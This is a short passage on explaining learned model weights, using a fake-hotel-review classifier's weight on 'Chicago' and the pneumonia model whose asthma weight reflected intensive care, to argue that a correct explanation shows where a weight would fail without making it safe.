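Adding phrases would not explain the weight of "Chicago", which comes from how people write about a hotel they have never visited. A reader would need to know something about the reviewers, or guess at the reason and test the guess on other reviews, as Qu and colleagues did with their language models.

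A correct explanation of a weight can show where the weight will fail, though it doesn't make the weight safe to use. The pneumonia model gave asthma a negative weight because patients with asthma received intensive care, so the weight would fail if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home.
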